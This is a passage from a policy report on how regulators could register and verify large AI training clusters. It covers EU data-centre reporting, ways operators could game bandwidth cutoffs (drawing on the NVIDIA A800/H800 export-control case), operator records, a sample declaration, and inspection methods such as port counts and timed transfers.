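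Landlords reported much better data on power. They have to know a tenant's power demand to supply it. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* found usable figures for installed computing power in 94% of the data centers that reported, and for the computing equipment's energy use in 96%. These percentages cover all types of data center, but more than half of those that reported were colocation facilities.

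Power draw is only a rough measure of AI capacity. A hall whose chips draw 21 megawatts could hold 30,000 H100s. It could also hold 17,500 GB200s, equivalent to between 35,000 and 61,000 H100s by the earlier estimate, or ordinary servers with no AI chips. A regulator could use a landlord's power figures to decide which tenants to question, but not to determine whether a tenant is above a threshold in OP/s.

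The EU's server figure wouldn't fill that gap even if every tenant supplied it. It is based on the speed of a server's central processors, so a server with eight H100s could score about the same as one with none. Tenants and landlords also misunderstood the measure. Dietrich reports that Equinix required its tenants to provide the figures but gave them the wrong definitions.

### The EU's bandwidth figure

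Under the EU scheme, operators also had to report the provisioned bandwidth into and out of the computer room, in gigabytes per second, summed over all connections and averaged over the year. This is close to a measure of aggregate bandwidth. If hall A of the model campus were reported separately, its 1,000 links of 800 Gbit/s to hall B would add 100,000 GB/s in each direction.

This figure would do little to help define the boundary of a cluster. It combines links to the next hall with links to the internet and doesn't identify what either connects to. The yearly average also hides temporary connections. If a tenant added 6.4 Tbit/s for one month, enough to run the reference job with another hall, the reported figure would rise by only about 0.53 Tbit/s.

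Operators also suggested dropping the traffic data as redundant, and the study noted that none of the scheme's four main efficiency measures needed it. The European Commission's draft amendment of March 2026, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), removed the traffic indicators because some operators had trouble reporting them. It also let landlords keep submitting partial server data indefinitely. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) links that concession to the difficulty of getting confidential data from tenants.

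The Commission revised the draft in July. None of the main changes listed in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) concerns colocation. The Commission approved the regulation in September, subject to two months' scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*.

### Who should report

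Dietrich proposes that whoever operates the computers should report their capacity directly to the government, under a unique anonymous identifier and broken down by data center. The duty would start at 100 to 250 kilowatts of equipment, which is about 140 to 360 H100s at 700 watts per chip, not counting the rest of each server.

The same approach would suit a register of AI clusters, with some changes. The chip owner, or a company that operates the chips for it, knows how many there are and how its network connects them. It can also add up chips across buildings with different landlords, which solves the problem of the customer with four landlords. Four unrelated tenants would each file their own report without needing to know what the others had.

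The regulator, at least, would need to know the tenants' names. If a company put each of four halls in a separate subsidiary, anonymous identifiers would conceal that the halls had the same owner. The regulator could still keep the names out of any published version. Given how tenants reacted to the Dutch publication, they are unlikely to trust a promise of confidentiality unless the law clearly protects it.

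Landlords could file a much shorter report to help officials check the owners' figures. Landlords know who rents each space, how much power it can draw and which cross-connects they have installed. Equinix tests faulty cross-connects end to end, so it must know where both ends are. It can't confirm a connection's speed, because the tenants choose the transceivers, but a list of 24 cables between two halls would give officials enough reason to ask about them.

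Customers need to report their own rentals only in unusual cases, because a cloud company can report how many chips it has rented to each large customer. But if a customer rents 30,000 chips from each of four companies, none of them knows the total. The customer should therefore report when its combined rentals exceed the threshold, and say whether it has connected the chips. To avoid counting chips twice, the register could give each group of machines an identification number and list its landlord, owner and user in separate fields.

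## How a bandwidth cutoff can be gamed

An owner can comply with a registration rule and still keep a large site out of the register by building a network with bandwidth just below the cutoff. There is no well-documented case of this with a cluster. The closest precedent comes from American export controls, which for a year depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. NVIDIA changed two of its products to get under that limit.

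### The 600 GB/s chip rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption that officials would refuse most applications. A chip needed a license if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure much like Total Processing Performance, which weights a chip's speed by bit length.

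The bureau's first condition added up all of a chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, so a maker gained nothing by splitting one fast connection into several slow ones. It used the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. It also covered chips "programmable to have" that speed, so a maker couldn't avoid the condition by selling a fast chip with a software limit that the buyer could remove.

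A month later, Lee (2022), in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported that NVIDIA was selling the A800 chip in China in place of the A100. The A800 moved data at 400 GB/s instead of 600. NVIDIA said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". NVIDIA then made the H800, a version of the H100 for China. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the H800's NVLink speed as 400 GB/s, down from 900 for the H100.

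| Chip | Transfer rate, both directions | Performance score | License needed under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 15,840 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 15,840 | No | Yes |

A chip needed a license only if it met both the performance and bandwidth conditions. The H800's performance was more than three times the limit, but it needed no license because its bandwidth was below the cutoff.

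In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the transfer rate. Its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributes the change to public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. In the revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explains that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", but it gives no measurements. The bureau wrote in one reply to a commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate, although the new conditions don't include it.

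Under the revision, a data center chip needed a full license if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a high "performance density" (its score divided by its area). The density condition stops buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that are just as powerful together. A plain cutoff of 1,600 would also have prevented this, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that it would have covered gaming chips and discontinued data center chips too. The bureau needed extra criteria to exclude those.

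Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) summarizes the message to chip designers as "The rules will catch up." The rules took a year to catch up, and the revision did not affect the chips that Chinese companies had already bought.

### What DeepSeek did with the H800

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In DeepSeek's own tests, it was the strongest open model at the time and comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

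The slower NVLink matters most for tensor parallelism, which produces the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips. DeepSeek saved enough memory to do without tensor parallelism. The company also wrote its own communication code and a scheduling method called DualPipe, which overlaps most of the communication between servers with computation. Each server had eight 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand cards, which Zhao and colleagues present as compensation for the slower NVLink, but a typical H100 server has the same eight cards.

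DeepSeek's H800s ran at about 39% of their 16-bit peak during pretraining, close to the 40% that the earlier examples assume for H100s. Zhao and colleagues put the arithmetic at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 for the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is 386 trillion operations per second per chip. Using the 16-bit peak somewhat overstates how fully the H800s were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high.

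Even an operator that changed nothing would have lost little speed. In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model, each chip sends 240 GB of tensor traffic per step. This takes 0.53 seconds at the H100's one-way speed of 450 GB/s and 1.2 seconds at the H800's 200 GB/s. Each step also includes 6 seconds of arithmetic, so the lower bandwidth makes it about 10% longer. As an analyst quoted by Lee said, the slower A800 was a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together. But a buyer could make up for a 10% slowdown with about 10% more chips, and the rule set no limit on how many it could buy.

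Slow connections can matter more when a trained model answers users. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 400 Gbit/s cards would limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for one user, while the scale-up network of a GB200 rack could in theory allow about 1,200.

### From chips to sites

The chip rule failed even though its drafters had measured bandwidth well. NVIDIA couldn't evade the limit by splitting links or using software, so it had to reduce the chip's bandwidth. This barely affected its customers because the limit was far above what training needed. A cutoff on the total bandwidth between data halls would fail the same way even if a regulator set it at 1% of the bandwidth inside a hall.

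Executive Order 14110 also had two conditions, so an owner could escape by failing either the network test or the single-site test.

The A800's reduced speed is also set permanently at the factory, whereas an operator can add a cable to a site in a day or switch on a port in minutes. The operator can therefore stay below the cutoff temporarily and then restore full speed. NVIDIA published the A800's speed in its data sheet, but usually only a site's operator knows how the site is wired.

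A regulator can apply a new definition in a registration rule to sites that already exist, so if an operator designs a site around one version of the rule, the next version can still cover it. Regulators don't have this advantage with export rules, which can't bring back chips that have already left the country.

The bureau could also drop bandwidth from its chip rule because a chip is clearly a single object. A cluster has no obvious edge, so a rule that ignores the network needs another way to decide which machines to count together. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with its 100 Gbit/s cutoff, less than two weeks after the bureau announced that it was dropping the bandwidth limit for chips. The two decisions are compatible because the chip rule used bandwidth to judge how dangerous a product was, while the order used it to decide which machines belonged to one cluster.

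The incentive to avoid a rule also varies. The export controls threatened to cost NVIDIA hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Fortune (2023). An owner who avoids a reporting rule saves a few hundred hours of paperwork and keeps some information private, which may not justify building an awkward network. Owners would have a much stronger incentive to avoid a rule that stopped construction, like the Senate bill.

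### Many links below the figure

A bandwidth cutoff for individual links gives operators a reason to use more, slower links, like the 200 links of 200 Gbit/s between halls C and D of the model campus. Fifty links of 800 Gbit/s would carry the same traffic, so the slower design needs 300 more transceivers, plus extra fiber and switch ports. Even if each slow transceiver cost as much as an 800 Gbit/s model, which is up to $1,200, the extra transceivers would add only $360,000 to a campus that costs about $5.8 billion at the earlier estimate of $48,000 per H100-equivalent.

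The usual reply is to add up the bandwidth of all the links, as the chip rule did from the start. Similarly, CSET explains that a maker can't avoid the export license requirement by putting several weaker chips on one circuit board, because exporters calculate performance for the whole board. A data hall has no boundary as natural as the circuit board for deciding which links to add up.

A cutoff on the total bandwidth of all links also counts connections that have nothing to do with training, such as those to a shared storage system. A drafter could exempt storage networks, but the fast ones can carry gradients, so the exemption would let developers evade the cutoff again.

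Deciding which networks to exempt also takes judgment. One commenter on the chip rule asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to exempt equipment for the office network of a supercomputer manufacturer. The bureau agreed that equipment with no part in making or running the supercomputer was outside the rule, but told exporters to analyze each case.

The 2022 rule used another approach, defining a supercomputer by the computing capacity inside a volume of 41,600 cubic feet, regardless of how the machines are linked. That volume fits 400 racks of the size in the rule's example, packed side by side. Nobody can evade this limit by using slower cables, but it counts machines that share a room even if no network joins them. It also works only for fairly low thresholds. At four H100 servers to a rack, 400 racks hold 12,800 chips, or 1.27 × 10^19 OP/s, about an eighth of the 10^20 threshold.

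### Links installed but switched off

If a rule counts only working links, an operator can install fast links and leave them off until after it has reported. On the model campus, halls B and C would need seven more 400 Gbit/s links to count as one cluster under the test of bandwidth per unit of capacity. The transceivers for seven idle links would cost less than $17,000, assuming they cost no more than 800 Gbit/s models. The bigger drawback is that B and C can't train together at a reasonable speed while the links are off, but this would hardly affect an operator that needs the combined halls for only one month a year.

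A cluster rule could follow the chip rule's phrase "programmable to have" and count every link that the operator could turn on without installing anything, at the manufacturer's highest rated speed. Software barriers between customers raise a similar problem. In both cases, a rule could disregard any limit that one company can remove alone.

Counting standby links toward the cutoff would cover some operators who have no plan to combine their halls, since many install these links in case the main ones fail. Two halls with 1 Tbit/s in use and another 1 Tbit/s on standby would exceed a 1.6 Tbit/s cutoff only because of the backup. This result is defensible because the operator could use both sets of links for training, but it penalizes a sensible precaution.

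Unused fiber is a harder case. Digging is expensive, so companies lay more strands than they need. If bare fiber counted, almost any two neighboring data centers with a shared duct could count as one cluster. Counting only links with transceivers and ports installed at both ends avoids this, but the operator can still add the equipment later.

A commenter on the Bureau of Industry and Security's supercomputer rule warned that the owner of a computer below the limit could quietly upgrade it past the limit after the exporter had checked. The bureau replied that it expected exporters only to consider the information they already had, not to collect statements from every computer user in China. A register can deal with upgrades better because it puts the duty on the operator, who knows about all of them. It could require the operator to give notice before turning on any link that would change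 the cluster's boundary.

### Ownership divided among affiliates

A company can put each hall in a separate subsidiary, so that no single legal entity owns enough chips to have to report them. A subsidiary costs little to set up, though running it adds accounts, contracts and perhaps tax. Developers often create a company for each building anyway, because lenders want to finance each building separately.

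A common-control clause closes this route by counting affiliates as one owner. The US Bureau of Industry and Security added a version of this clause to its export controls in 2023, after reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. The revised rule requires a license for any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer is located. According to CSET, the bureau had never before used the location of a company's headquarters to prevent circumvention.

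A test based on common control alone would treat businesses as one cluster even if they shared only an investor. If one fund controlled two cloud companies in different states, each with 60,000 H100s, the test would count them as a single cluster with a capacity of 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s, even if the companies competed and had no link between them. A drafter can limit this error by combining commonly controlled halls only when they also pass a test of location or connection.

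A common-control clause for clusters would also miss chips that a company rents rather than owns, unless customers reported their combined rentals. The 2023 chip rule had the same gap: it stopped Chinese companies from buying restricted chips for their data centers abroad, but CSET notes that they could still rent them from American and other foreign cloud companies. The bureau asked for comments on that problem but didn't resolve it.

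### Sites just below the line

Drafters can't foresee every way around a rule, so some rules include a general clause against avoidance. Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" in the revised chip controls for chips that are below the new limit but "contravene the original intention of the rule". Exporters may have to notify the government about these chips, which could need a license later. The government has 25 days to decide whether a shipment can go ahead.

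A cluster rule could similarly require a short notice from the owner of any site with more than half the threshold capacity. The owner of Halls A, B and C of the model campus, which together have 8.91 × 10^19 OP/s, would have to file one. So would an owner with two halls and 5.94 × 10^19 OP/s who had never thought about the cutoff. This extra filing would be a small burden if the notice were only a page long, and officials would learn which sites were bunched just under the threshold.

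The alternative is to cover a site whenever its owner designed it to avoid the rule. This reaches fewer innocent owners, but officials must prove the owner's purpose. A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to use such a test for computers that contain a single restricted chip, exempting them unless someone had put the chip there to evade the license requirement. The bureau refused, saying that it needed the wider coverage to prevent circumvention. Its test covers some computers that were not built to evade the requirement, but officials can apply it by looking at the machine.

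### Figures that go out of date

A cutoff can also become outdated without anyone trying to avoid it. The 2022 export rule reprinted an older entry for microprocessors with links of 2.5 MB/s between them. The same rule added an entry for chips with a total transfer rate of 150 GB/s, which is 60,000 times as fast. The old figure had once singled out unusual hardware, but by 2022 it was almost useless for identifying hardware worth watching.

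Changes in technology can let operators escape a fixed cutoff at no cost, but they often work against operators instead. As ordinary ports get faster, the cutoff covers networks that its drafters meant to exclude. If the storage ports of a typical H100 server doubled in speed, they would exceed the cutoff in the Commerce proposal. Better software can have the opposite effect, because it lets operators train over slower links, as DeepSeek did. A regulator might therefore have to raise the cutoff to exclude storage networks and lower it to cover training, which no single figure can do.

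Scheduled revision at least keeps outdated limits from staying in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will regularly review its chip controls, particularly any numerical limits. A revision can also add a new kind of limit instead of changing the existing one, as MIRI did in April 2026 when it amended its draft treaty to include a memory limit.

Frequent revision makes planning harder. A data center takes years to build, so one designed to fall well outside the rule might be covered by the time it opens. Commenters on the chip controls asked for more time before new limits took effect. The bureau refused a six-month delay because Chinese buyers could have used it to stockpile equipment, and settled on 30 days for most provisions. A register can allow a longer delay, since the sites will still be there when the new figure applies, but a long delay before a construction ban would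 give developers time to start building.

### Avoidance and ordinary engineering

Many networks fall below a bandwidth cutoff for reasons unrelated to the law. DeepSeek built its training network as several parallel planes with two layers of switches, which Zhao and colleagues say was cheaper than the usual three layers. These planes can look like separate networks on a wiring plan. Meta saved cables by giving each chip in its Llama 3 cluster only 57 Gbit/s across the top layer.

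The A800 is a clearer case because it was an A100 with a slower connection and no engineering advantage, and NVIDIA openly said the chip met the government's test. At a data center, similar evidence might be a design that costs more than the operator's usual one, appears soon after a rule takes effect and has no benefit except a lower reading on the regulator's measure. Operators will often dispute such evidence. For example, an operator might say, perhaps truthfully, that it separated two halls to contain failures.

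The reason for a cluster's design shouldn't affect whether its owner has to register. Two halls with the same chips and cables can train the same model whether their designer wanted to save money or avoid registration. The reason is more relevant to penalties. An owner who exceeded the cutoff by accident could get time to file a late report, while one who hid a link could pay a fine.

Owners of clusters near the cutoff also need a way to find out whether it applies to them. A commenter on the chip controls warned that companies unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and give up legitimate business. The bureau lets exporters describe a doubtful transaction and ask for an advisory opinion. A cluster register could offer the same service before an operator lays any cable, although officials would need enough network engineers to read the plans.

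## What operators can document and what others can check

Operators of large clusters already keep most of the records that regulators would need to apply a bandwidth rule, because their engineers use them to find faults and place jobs. But every kind of record is incomplete, and the gaps are often at the edge of a hall, where a regulator needs the most detail.

### Records that operators already keep

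The first records are the plans and purchase lists from construction, which buyers of computing time sometimes ask for. SF Compute's *Cluster Technical Requirements*, a list for companies that host H100 clusters, includes a full bill of materials, diagrams of the racks and network, and an in-person or remote inspection. Plans may be the only record of fiber that has no equipment attached. They go out of date when a technician moves a cable without correcting the drawing.

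Software can also map a working network. The Linux manual page *ibnetdiscover(8)* describes a program that explores an InfiniBand network and lists all its nodes and links. NVIDIA documents a companion tool that reports on the link at each port. Another program, described in *ibdiscover(8)*, compares the latest map with the one the administrator expects and prints the differences. On Ethernet, switches can regularly send their names and port numbers to their direct neighbors, and software can assemble these messages into a similar map.

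Such a map may be minutes old, but it covers only equipment that is switched on and responding. It leaves out idle links, unlit fiber and optical circuit switches. The map also ends where the network technology changes. Suppose halls A and B of the model campus share one InfiniBand network, C and D share another, and the single cable between B and C carries Ethernet. Neither InfiniBand map would include that cable, although it determines whether the two pairs count as one cluster under a 100 Gbit/s cutoff.

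Many operators also have a topology file for Slurm, a program that assigns jobs to servers. SchedMD's *Topology Guide* explains how the file lists the servers on each switch so that Slurm can place a job on machines that are close together. Slurm doesn't gather this information itself, so an administrator writes the file or generates it with a separate tool. CoreWeave, a cloud company, generates it automatically from labels on its servers. According to SchedMD's *topology.conf*, edits to the file normally take effect only after a restart or a reload command.

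The Slurm file is poor evidence of bandwidth. It has an optional field for link speed, but the units are arbitrary and Slurm doesn't use the number. SchedMD advises administrators to simplify the network's description in the file, because a full list of switches slows scheduling. In one example, a network with four lower and four upper switches is listed as four lower switches and one upper switch. Administrators can also use one copy of Slurm to manage several physically separate clusters, so two halls in the same file may have no fast link between them.

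Usage logs record how much data passed through each port. Low traffic doesn't prove that two halls worked separately, because a training run may use only a small part of a fast connection's capacity. For example, the connection between Halls C and D carries up to 40 Tbit/s. If the halls trained the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example together, each would send 2 TB of gradients in 0.4 seconds and then compute for 10 seconds. A five-minute average would show the connection as about 96% idle.

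Cloud customers can see less of the network. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 topology works* describes a service that lists three or four "network nodes" for each rented server, one for each layer of the network. Two servers with the same bottom node are close together, while two that share only the top node are further apart. Each node represents a group of physical switches, according to NVIDIA's *AWS Topology Provider*. The lists don't include link speeds. Google and Oracle give customers similar labels for groups of nearby machines.

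Customers can look up only their own running servers. According to AWS's *InstanceTopology*, AWS scrambles the node names differently for each account, so two customers on the same physical server see different names and couldn't combine their lists to map the whole site. A regulator could rent servers in two halls under one account and learn whether they share a node, but not how much bandwidth connects them.

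| Record | What it shows | How current it is | Who holds it | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and purchase lists | Intended cables and equipment | Construction or last correction | Operator, builder, sometimes landlord | Later changes, tenants' own cables |
| Network discovery map | Working devices and links | Minutes, if run regularly | Operator of that network | Idle links, unlit fiber, optical switches, other networks |
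| Slurm topology file | Groups of servers for placing jobs | Last edit and reload | Whoever schedules the jobs | Real speeds, many switches |
| Usage logs | Traffic at each port | Seconds to minutes | Operator | Spare capacity, purpose of traffic |
| Cloud topology service | Relative position of rented servers | Time of the request | Cloud company and customer | Speeds, other customers' servers |

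None of these records covers another tenant's equipment, except that a tenant's map may include the neighbor's port at the far end of a cross-connect.

### A one-page declaration

A regulator could ask for a summary of these records instead of the records themselves. The declaration below describes the model campus, except that the operator has installed seven more links between halls B and C and left them switched off.

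| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time described | Noon UTC, November 30, 2026 |
| Chips | 30,000 H100s in each of halls A, B, C and D |
| Capacity | 2.97 × 10^19 OP/s per hall (16-bit, no sparsity) |
| A to B | 1,000 links of 800 Gbit/s; total 800,000 Gbit/s each way |
| B to C | 1 link of 400 Gbit/s; total 400 Gbit/s each way |
| C to D | 200 links of 200 Gbit/s; total 40,000 Gbit/s each way |
| A to C, A to D, B to D | No direct links |
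| Installed but switched off | 7 links of 400 Gbit/s between B and C |
| Fiber with no equipment | 80 strands between B and C |
| Highest totals since the last declaration | Same as above |
| Links leaving the campus | 2 of 100 Gbit/s from hall A, to internet carriers |
| Networks included | All, including storage and management |
| Signed by | Head of network operations, for the owner of all four halls |

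Officials can use this page to apply any of the bandwidth tests, because it gives the number and speed of the links as well as the totals. Under the test of bandwidth per unit of capacity, for example, the campus counts as two clusters below the threshold if only working links are included, but as one cluster above it if the seven idle links are included too.

The entry for the highest totals includes links that the operator turned on only temporarily. Someone who runs the network should sign the page, because a company lawyer could honestly sign one that the engineers knew was wrong.

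The declaration covers 1,208 links between halls but omits the wiring inside them. Four full three-layer networks of this size would have about 600,000 switch ports, or five for each chip. Omitting the internal wiring shortens the form and reveals less about the design, but it means the regulator accepts each hall as one unit. If an owner claimed that a single hall contained several clusters, the form would need an extra line for each group of machines.

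### Counting ports and fibers

An inspector who checked ports at random would probably miss a few hidden links. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use a standard formula for sampling records of data traffic, and it works for ports too. If a fraction f of the entries are false, the probability that k random checks find at least one is

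1 − (1 − f)^k.

With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of finding a problem that affects 0.1% of entries. But if the operator had left the seven idle links off the form, they would occupy only seven of roughly 150,000 switch ports in hall B, and the same 3,200 checks would have a 14% chance of finding at least one of them.

Counting every fiber is much easier where the cables leave the hall. In NVIDIA's 2-kilometer design, the 1,000 links from A to B need 4,000 strands. The eight links between halls B and C need 16 strands, and the cable between them holds 96, including 80 unused strands. An inspector could check these numbers against the panels on both sides of the wall and then look for any other cable route out of the hall.

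The inspector also has to identify the transceivers and ports at both ends, because the number of strands alone doesn't limit the bandwidth. With the same type of transceiver, the 80 unused strands could carry 40 more links of 400 Gbit/s, adding 16 Tbit/s. Equipment that sends more colors of light down each strand could carry far more.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that inspectors couldn't repeatedly examine every chip in the world's data centers. It recommends one full inspection of a site, smaller ones after maintenance or when another party raises a concern, and random visits for checks that require someone on site. For a network declaration, the full inspection could cover the edge of every hall, and later visits could concentrate on changes.

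Seals could reduce the number of visits. Harack and colleagues mention identifying chips cheaply by applying adhesive glitter and photographing its random pattern, which is hard to reproduce. An inspector could put the same material over an unused port or the door of a fiber cabinet. A broken seal would give inspectors a reason to return, though it wouldn't prove a violation, since the operator might have needed the port for a repair.

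### A timed exchange of data

Inspectors could also have servers in two halls send each other a fixed amount of data and time the transfer. By the earlier calculation, the 2 TB of gradients in the trillion-parameter example should take 40 seconds to cross between B and C at the declared bandwidth. A much shorter time would show that the declaration was false. With all eight links on, for example, the transfer would take 5 seconds. The test needs enough machines to fill the connection. Each H100's network card sends 400 Gbit/s, so the inspectors would need at least 100 chips on each side to test C and D, and 2,000 on each side to test A and B. The test would interrupt other jobs, so the best time to run it is before a new hall enters service. SF Compute already requires a test period of at least 48 hours for new equipment.

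The exchange proves only that the halls have at least a certain bandwidth. An operator that wants its halls to look disconnected can slow the traffic or leave links off, so a slow result is weak evidence of disconnection unless someone also counts the ports. The test is much stronger when a bidder wants its sites to count as one gigafactory, because software cannot make a link carry more than its hardware allows.

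Light in fiber takes 20 microseconds to travel 2 kilometers and back, so a reply within that time proves that the path is no longer than 2 kilometers. A slower reply doesn't prove that the path is longer, because the operator can add a delay.

### Past jobs, sales records and staff

Past jobs can reveal a connection that is no longer there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors examine cloud companies' allocation logs, billing records and usage data to calculate how much computing each customer received:

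operations = peak operations per second per chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

A customer that used 60,000 H100s at 40% of their peak rate for 30 days would have performed about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. The total would be the same whether the chips ran one job across halls B and C or two separate jobs of 30,000 chips each. A regulator interested in cluster boundaries would therefore need the allocation log, which can show which servers worked on each job and when.

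The speed of a job can also be evidence of an undeclared link. With the single declared link, halls B and C would run the reference job at only 20% of full speed. If the log shows that they ran at 90%, the operator might have used an undeclared link, or it might have exchanged gradients less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the same single link would allow 96% of full speed. Officials would have to ask about the software before accusing the operator of hiding a link.

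An operator could disguise a joint run by logging it as two jobs. Billing records make this harder when an outside customer paid for the computing, but they help less when a company trains its own model on its own chips.

Suppliers' sales records offer a check from outside the company. Chip sales are a good check on the number of chips, but transceiver sales are a weak check on the wiring. The seven undeclared links would need 14 transceivers, which would look like ordinary spares because the network inside one hall has about 90,000 links, many with a transceiver at each end. Sales of deep-buffer switches are more useful, because operators need them mainly for long connections and buy fewer of them, but an invoice doesn't show where the buyer installed the equipment.

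Network engineers and cable contractors know what they installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use. How well these programs work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A few technicians could install seven links in an afternoon, so a whistleblower is more likely to expose a large project than a small one.

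Officials can combine these methods, but the gain depends on how independent they are. Harack and colleagues give the example of two checks that a violator has a 20% and a 5% chance of evading. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. A discovery map and a usage log from the same administrator are not independent, because one person could alter both. An inspector's fiber count and a customer's invoices are closer to independent.

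### What images and permits reveal

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment, substations and construction progress. Permits may list floor area and the number of backup generators, and utility filings may give the planned power supply. An analyst can use these to estimate how many chips a site could hold. Harack and colleagues suggest that even rough electricity data could expose data centers missing from a country's declarations.

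The images reveal much less about cables. A trench between two buildings is visible while it is open, and a permit to dig up a road may give the route. Neither shows how many strands the operator pulled through the duct or which equipment is attached to them. The model campus would look the same from above whether B and C had one working link between them or eight, and its chips would draw up to 84 megawatts in both cases. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods.

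Fast power meters might reveal more, because chips in a large training run tend to pause and restart together. Meta's account of training Llama 3 describes resulting power swings of tens of megawatts. If the power use of two halls rose and fell in step for weeks, the halls would probably be working on the same job. But an operator can smooth the swings with batteries or filler calculations. Harack and colleagues caution that even detailed power data can't yet reliably show what kind of work a data center is doing.

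### Limiting bandwidth instead of measuring it

Some proposals would have inspectors restrict the network so that they don't need to know exactly how the operator uses it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing chips into "pods" with fast connections inside and very slow ones outside. A pod could still answer users' questions, since text is a small amount of data, but the slow connections would make it hard to join a large training run, which requires exchanging far more data in the form of gradients.

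Their worked example uses pods of 128 H100s and the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters:

1. In ordinary data-parallel training, each pod sends and receives about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction.
2. A pod that only runs the finished model needs at most about 85 KB/s for text, roughly 1.5 million times less.
3. Better methods might let pods exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100. The training traffic would then fall to 13.1 MB/s.
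4. To make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, the limit has to be about 125 KB/s, or 1 megabit per second.

The pod limit of 1 megabit per second is 25,000 times lower than the 25 Gbit/s cutoff in MIRI's draft agreement. The cutoff determines which chips a state must declare, while the pod limit restricts chips that inspectors already know about. The model campus would be divided into about 940 pods. Copying the Llama model into one of them at the limit would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that allows full speed for short periods, perhaps once every 48 hours.

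Inspectors and cameras would check the position of the switch. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden radios, since a wireless link of about 500 Mbit/s, as fast as a 5G phone's, could be enough for a pod to take part in training. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A register with a cutoff of 1.6 Tbit/s between halls wouldn't need this precaution, because reaching the cutoff would take 3,200 such links.

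Harack and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a few dozen chips have a single slow connection to the rest of the world. They warn that an operator could easily rewire it, so inspectors would have to monitor it comprehensively. Scher and Thiergart also note that the limit might prevent users from producing images or video with a pod. Better training methods could force regulators to lower the limit further.

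Another approach is to record the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" for every connection between a data center and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. Verifiers would receive only the hashes, but they could later pick some and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the verifiers.

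If a regulator treated each hall as its own data center, the gateway could also cover the links between halls. Storing the data would be a serious problem, because the operator has to keep everything the device hashes for as long as the rules require. A job that sends 1.6 Tbit/s would produce about 17 petabytes a day in each direction. At full speed, the links between A and B would produce 8.6 exabytes a day, 500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for exchanges between language models and their users, which involve far less data, and left devices for a cluster's internal network to later work.

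These tools are at different stages:

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Discovery maps, port counts, timed exchanges | Uses existing equipment |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Ready to use, according to Baker and colleagues; effectiveness uncertain |
| Pods with slow outside links | Feasible in under two years, by Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate |
| Gateway that hashes outside traffic | Design; a demonstration device might take a small team a few months |
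| Taps on traffic between chips | Suitable devices and methods of analysis still an open problem in 2025 |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify detailed rules on computing in data centers, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verifying a register of connections requires much less, because it only involves establishing which links exist. Verifying a treaty that limits training also involves establishing what the chips are computing, and the chip-use verification in the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It is this harder kind of check.

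### Objections to a register of network maps

Companies could object that their wiring is a trade secret. A full map would show how an operator saves money on switches, how it groups its chips and perhaps how it divides its models among them. This is a good reason not to collect full maps routinely, but a weaker objection to the one-page declaration, which gives only totals between halls. Operators already show network diagrams to some buyers to win business. But they can choose those buyers and sign contracts with them, so a law would need to provide comparable protection and penalties for officials who leak.

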